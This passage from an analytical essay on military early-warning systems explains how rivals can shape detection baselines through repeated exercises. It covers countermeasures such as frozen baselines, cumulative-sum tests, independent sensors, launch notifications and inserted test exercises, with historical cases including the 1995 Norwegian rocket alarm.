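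A provoked alarm can also work against the attacker by putting the defender's forces on alert. Bombers with crews aboard and engines running are harder to destroy on the ground. Provoking false alarms works only if the defender stops taking such precautions before the real attack, and Strategic Air Command had not stopped by June 1980. Regional missile-warning crews accept more false reports because sheltering takes little effort. They would be especially hard to wear down if they kept sheltering at each alarm.

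In nuclear warning, provocation could start the war that it was meant to prepare for. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the November 1979 error, UPI reports, although the faulty computers were American. The danger grows with every alarm. If each has a probability q of leading to a nuclear launch, the probability that at least one of n alarms does so is

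1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q, the probability that a single false alarm leads to a nuclear launch, is only 1 in 1,000. One alarm every ten days for three years makes about 110 alarms, and the probability that at least one of them leads to a launch is about 10%. Nobody knows the true value of q, and it would be much higher in a crisis. A state would have to run this risk repeatedly before gaining anything from alarm fatigue, and the alarms most likely to change a nuclear crew's behaviour are also the ones most likely to lead to a launch.

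## Ways to protect a baseline

The flight counter described earlier missed a doubling because it compared each week with the previous 52, which were rising too. The simplest repair is to store the average from a trusted period, never update it, and compare new activity with both that average and the updated baseline. When flights grow by 1% a week, they pass a fixed limit of 130 in week 27, while the rolling rule never raises an alarm.

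If a system checks activity against both a frozen baseline and a regularly retrained one, a sudden surge sets off both alarms, but slow growth sets off only the frozen baseline's alarm. When only that alarm goes off, analysts know the growth was gradual, but they still have to find out whether the rival has bought more aircraft or is staging flights to make heavier activity look normal.

A frozen baseline soon produces false alarms, as Han and colleagues found when they tested detectors on a Chinese electricity company's control system. The detectors read the logs of individual machines for 18 weeks from October 2021. The table shows how many of their alarms the company's analyst judged false.

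| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The causes were ordinary: device B had many more users and heavier file transfers, and device C started its services in a different order after a system update. Armies change more slowly than servers, but with a frozen baseline every new base or squadron would set off a lasting alarm. Such a baseline is therefore practical only for a few important quantities that somebody reviews by hand. It also fails if the rival had already shaped its activity during the period the defender trusts as normal. If staff replace it every January with last year's average, it becomes a rolling baseline that updates once a year.

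Disease surveillance uses a milder version, in which the baseline moves forward but leaves out the most recent days. This gap keeps the start of an outbreak from raising the baseline used to judge the rest of it. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a rule that leaves two days between the baseline and the day under test. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* leaves ten days and also filters suspected outbreaks out of the baseline.

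With a ten-week gap, the flight counter would sound an alarm in week 31. An adversary who knew about the gap could still avoid an alarm by slowing the increase to just over 0.7% a week, but doubling would then take about 95 weeks instead of 70, which gives the defender about half a year more.

### Adding up small departures

A fixed limit wastes information, because it treats 25 weeks slightly above normal the same as 25 normal weeks. The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to monitor factory processes, adds the small departures together. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives gradual shifts as its main use. Each week the test updates a running total:

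S = max(0, previous S + y − m − k)

where y is this week's count, m is the reference mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so quiet weeks do not build up credit that could hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose that flights normally vary around 100 a week with a standard deviation of 10, and that the defender sets k at 5 and h at 50. If growth is smooth, the alarms sound in these weeks:

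| Growth per week | Fixed limit of 130 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 53 | 23 |
| 0.25% | 106 | 39 |

The advantage is larger when the adversary moves more slowly. With no growth, random variation would set off this test about once every 18 years on average. Lowering h to 40 would set off the alarm for 1% growth only one week earlier, but would increase false alarms to about one every six and a half years.

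Innocent growth is the larger problem. If a new squadron permanently adds ten flights a week, the total rises by five a week, passes 50 in week 11, and keeps rising until somebody changes the reference mean. If staff reset the mean to the current level after every alarm and scale the other settings to match, an adversary increasing its flights by 1% a week would set off four alarms before flights had doubled. Each alarm gives staff a chance to ask what has changed, but the method doesn't protect them if they explain all four away.

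*Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) tested the cumulative sum method against three methods from an American outbreak-warning system that compare current illness with a seven-day baseline. The researchers simulated outbreaks of 3 to 15 days on top of 12 patterns of background illness, and set the thresholds so that every method had the same average time between false signals. The cumulative sum method did significantly better for all 12 patterns.

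That result does not carry over directly to baseline shaping, which takes months or years. Fricker and his co-authors also applied the test to the errors of a forecast that allowed for a trend and that they refitted every day to recent data. If flights grew steadily, such a forecast would predict most of the growth and leave little error for the test to add up, so the reference mean has to stay fixed against a patient adversary.

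### Asking people what has changed

A warning system can also wait for a human decision before updating its baseline. OWAD, built by Han and colleagues, first rescales a detector's scores so that each one shows how a new observation ranks among past normal ones. It then compares the distributions of old and new scores. To test whether the difference is more than chance, it shuffles the old and new scores together many times and counts how often a random split differs as much as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, OWAD concludes that normal behaviour has shifted.

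OWAD selects a small set of new observations for people to label, chosen to reproduce the new distribution of scores when combined with old observations that still look typical. During retraining, it limits changes to the internal settings that matter most for old behaviour that is still typical, and allows larger changes to the others.

The method worked well when behaviour changed for innocent reasons. On logs from a supercomputer, with people labelling at most 30% of the new data, false alarms fell from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Two test periods later, without another update, the updated detector gave 2,519 false alarms, compared with 6,585 from the original. At the electricity company, an operator needed about half an hour to label and explain some 200 log entries from one device. The company trial measured only false alarms, because nobody had a record of real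 attacks on those machines.

Han and colleagues left deliberate attacks on OWAD to future work, and a rival's exercises would be a hard case. Suppose OWAD detects an increase in landing drills and selects the 20 most informative for an analyst to label. All 20 really were drills, so the analyst labels them normal. OWAD then adapts to the baseline the rival has shaped, with very little labelling. Because it is designed to discard outdated behaviour, it may also lose the quieter routine that came before.

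The statistical test can also miss slow change. False alarms on device A rose from 14 to 79, but the test found no significant shift. An adversary who kept each change that small might never trigger OWAD's request for labels.

After a peaceful exercise, the analyst needs to ask why there are more exercises than last year and what evidence there is apart from the exercises themselves. This is harder to answer than whether the exercise was an attack. A delivery of new landing craft would justify updating the baseline, while unexplained growth would stay out of it. Over time, the unexplained observations would accumulate and cause more alarms, and analysts under pressure to clear them might accept weak explanations. Robust statistics such as ANTIDOTE's can't replace this check, because they assume that an adversary hasn't manipulated most of the record.

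### Measuring how soon a force could attack

An analyst can also stop asking whether activity is unusual and ask how soon the force could attack. If an attack needs several things, the earliest possible date depends on whichever will take longest:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where each t is the time needed to get one of them ready. Suppose that a landing needs troops at the ports (2 days away), fuel (6 days), ferries (10 days) and field hospitals (14 days). The earliest attack is 14 days off. A defender who needs 2 days to decide and 9 to mobilise has 3 days to spare. If the rival sets up the field hospitals during an exercise and leaves them near the coast, T falls to 10 days and the defender is a day short.

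Repetition doesn't weaken this indicator. The tenth exercise that leaves hospitals behind shortens the time needed to attack as much as the first did. The tanks that the Russian 41st Army left near Voronezh in 2021 kept that time shorter all summer, even as they became familiar.

The drawback of capability indicators is that a capable neighbour can keep them switched on for years. Long-range missiles are always ready to fire within minutes, so a capability indicator for them would never switch off. Even with slower forces, the defender must either match the neighbour's readiness or accept being less ready.

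Capability indicators also depend on a correct list of what the attacker needs, and Israel got that list wrong in 1973. Part of its "conception" was that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases. But Egypt planned a limited crossing of the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, which did not require those aircraft. In 2023 Israeli commanders similarly believed that Hamas could not mount a large attack. Analysts should therefore work out what the smallest attack worth making would require, rather than what the defender would want in the attacker's place.

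### Independent sensors

R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, argued that several independent kinds of sensor are harder to fool than one. A jammer can keep a radar from detecting ships, but hiding those ships from aircraft, agents and radio listeners takes separate efforts, all of which have to be consistent with one another.

Suppose three independent sensors each catch 90% of preparations and each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary days. The defender must still decide how many sensors have to agree before raising a warning.

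| Alarm sounds when | Preparations caught | Ordinary days flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor flags the day | 99.9% | About 3% |
| Any two agree | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree before raising an alarm does better than any single sensor on both counts. Requiring all three to agree would let an adversary prevent an alarm by defeating one. Buying and staffing three kinds of sensor is expensive.

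The figures also assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which is reasonable when the adversary uses decoys or false signals, such as the false identities that Chinese fishing boats broadcast near Taiwan. But all the sensors will detect a real exercise, just as infrared satellites and radars both correctly confirm a test launch. Adding a fourth camera over the same garrison would only show the same exercise more clearly.

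Jones's rule helps against baseline shaping only if some sources observe things that the exercise does not need to include. Washington had such a source in late 2021, in its intelligence about Russian planning. Agents and intercepted messages can reveal an order to attack, but they take years to develop, and a rival can feed false reports through them, as Hamas did with double agents. Financial records and shipping bookings are easier to obtain, though they may show a change only late in the preparations.

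### Announcing activity in advance

States can also tell each other what they are about to do. The defender can then treat announced activity as explained and focus more on unannounced activity.

| Agreement | What states announce | Notice required | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | Covers only two countries, now the United States and Russia |
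| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch, with no fixed period | Not legally binding, and China, Iran and North Korea did not join |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Exercises in Europe with at least 9,000 troops, or set numbers of heavy weapons | 42 days | Surprise exercises need no notice until the troops begin |

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also provided for launch notifications. It expired on 5 February 2026, and Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally. The expiry did not end the 1988 agreement, which is separate and has no end date. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, published the day New START expired, Igor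 Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst who edits a defence magazine and does not speak for the government, called continued notification "essential".

The Hague Code and the Vienna Document have no expiry date, but an agreement can stop working while it remains in force. Russia stopped supplying its annual military data under the Vienna Document in 2023, and it had used gaps in the rules for years before that. Snap exercises need no advance notice, and Russia held one in February 2014 that coincided with its seizure of Crimea. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western officials thought the real number was several times higher.

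### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Advance notice protects a warning system only if it reaches the system's operators. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but gave a launch period of several weeks because the date depended on conditions.

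The notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They saw a multi-stage rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American missile submarines might operate. One fear was that a single missile could explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to deciding to launch.

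RSIS uses the incident to show the value of time for reassessment, but the incident also shows how notices get lost. Suppose a notice has to pass from a foreign ministry to a defence ministry, then to the warning headquarters, the radar station and finally the crew on duty. If each of the four transfers works 95% of the time, the notice reaches the crew only 81% of the time. If the crew had to acknowledge every notice, a missing acknowledgement would reveal the failure before the launch. This takes little effort, but it needs staff at both ends who treat routine messages as important.

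The US missile-warning instruction that Hayes analysed has a category for this kind of event. It sorts domestic and cooperative launches into three types by whether sensors are likely to detect them and whether they could become reportable. Research rockets are in the third type, whose detection is "not expected but possible". Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should share such warning procedures with each other as a minimum step towards avoiding nuclear war. Shared procedures would help a state avoid causing an alarm by accident, but they would also help a state that wanted to cause an alarm, or avoid causing one, on purpose.

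### Notification as cover

An attacker can announce an exercise to cover the movement of its forces, as Soviet planners did before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. If states planning an attack announce exercises as readily as other states do, an announcement provides no evidence about intent.

An exercise that departs from its announced plan can still provide evidence of an attack. Union Resolve, for example, ran past its announced end in February 2022, four days before the invasion. If one innocent exercise in 20 overruns and an exercise covering an invasion always does, an overrun multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. The defender gets no such evidence if the attack comes before the announced end. In October 1973, Egypt attacked a day before Tahrir 41 was due to finish.

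The crew should therefore keep announced activity in view. They can note the promised place, dates, size and impact area, and treat any mismatch as more serious than it would have been without a notice. A missile launched on the announced day but headed outside the announced impact area deserves an immediate alarm. This approach takes more work than deleting announced exercises from the screen, and busy staff like announcements because they save that work.

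### Responses that a defender can afford to repeat

None of these safeguards stops a rival from provoking alarms. A defender can, however, make each alarm cheap to answer. RSIS proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can the defender reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
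- Does it narrow future options before the defender is confident about what is happening?

Here is how some common responses might score.

| Response | Visible to the rival? | Reversible? | Commits the defender or narrows its options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second analyst checks the data | No | Yes | No |
| Crews wake up and test equipment | Barely | Yes | No |
| Aircraft disperse to other airfields | Yes | Yes, within days | Slightly |
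| The army calls up reservists | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Somewhat |
| The government publicly promises to defend an ally | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

The defender can take the steps near the top when the probability of attack is low and save the others for stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a rival provoked an alarm every ten days, or 1,000 in a little over 27 years. If two people spent an hour checking each alarm, the checks would take 2,000 working hours in total, about one person's working year, while the rival would have had to stage 1,000 provocations.

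Responses that take little effort also limit the damage from a false alarm. Under the American instruction, a unit that sends a false missile report to regional commanders must immediately send a cancellation, and it can disconnect its reporting system if a fault keeps producing false data. A cancellation helps most when nobody has yet done anything the other side could see.

But a graded response can be too small. On the night of 6 October 2023, Israel prepared for a raid by a few squads, and thousands of attackers came. Some of the early steps in a graded response therefore have to protect against the worst plausible attack. Waking the soldiers along the Gaza border would have been reversible and hard for Hamas to see. RSIS accepts that delay may be too dangerous in some crises, and the defender has less time for gradual steps when an attack can arrive in minutes.

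Small safeguards may also become a formality. After hundreds of alarms, for example, the second analyst may approve the first one's conclusion without opening the images. The defender can find out whether this has happened only by testing the analysts with something they should catch.

### Testing with inserted exercises

Medical researchers already test outbreak detectors by inserting artificial epidemics into real clinic records. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* describes doing this over 52 cycles in a year, and measuring how long the system took to raise its first true alarm and how many false alarms it gave at each threshold.

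A military warning service could partly make up for the lack of real attacks by testing its system on a copy of its data with simulated attack preparations added. If the system caught 30 varied preparations in a row, its operators could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 10% of preparations like those. This estimate would not cover kinds of preparation that the test's designers had not thought of.

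Repeating the same test can also reveal baseline shaping while it is happening. Suppose the operators of the flight counter insert an imaginary count of 200 every week while real flights grow by 1% a week. The inserted count is twice the rolling mean at the start, 1.54 times the mean after a year, and only 1.28 times the mean by week 70, when it no longer sets off the alarm as it once did. The operators can see that their detector has become less sensitive without knowing why flights have grown. A frozen set of tests gives much of the protection of a frozen baseline without daily false alarms, although somebody still has to decide what to do when the scores fall.

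Tests can also keep people alert. A crew that has had 1,000 provoked alarms and only one real one has almost no experience of alarms that deserve a full response. If 1,000 realistic tests were added, about half of all alarms would deserve one, as far as the crew could tell beforehand. Airport security services use the same idea when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The tests take up working time, and crews must not be able to recognise them, or they will learn to catch only the tests.

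Simulated attacks must stay out of the live warning system unless everyone who receives them can identify them. Test data caused the American missile alert of November 1979. The instruction that Hayes analysed has crews say "exercise, exercise, exercise" before a practice voice report. That prevents a practice attack from starting a real response, but it also tells everyone on the call that they are being tested, so the exercise can't show how they would react to an alarm they believed was real. A service can secretly test its analysts on copied data, where a mistake has no consequences, but it can't safely run secret tests on the people who would advise a president.
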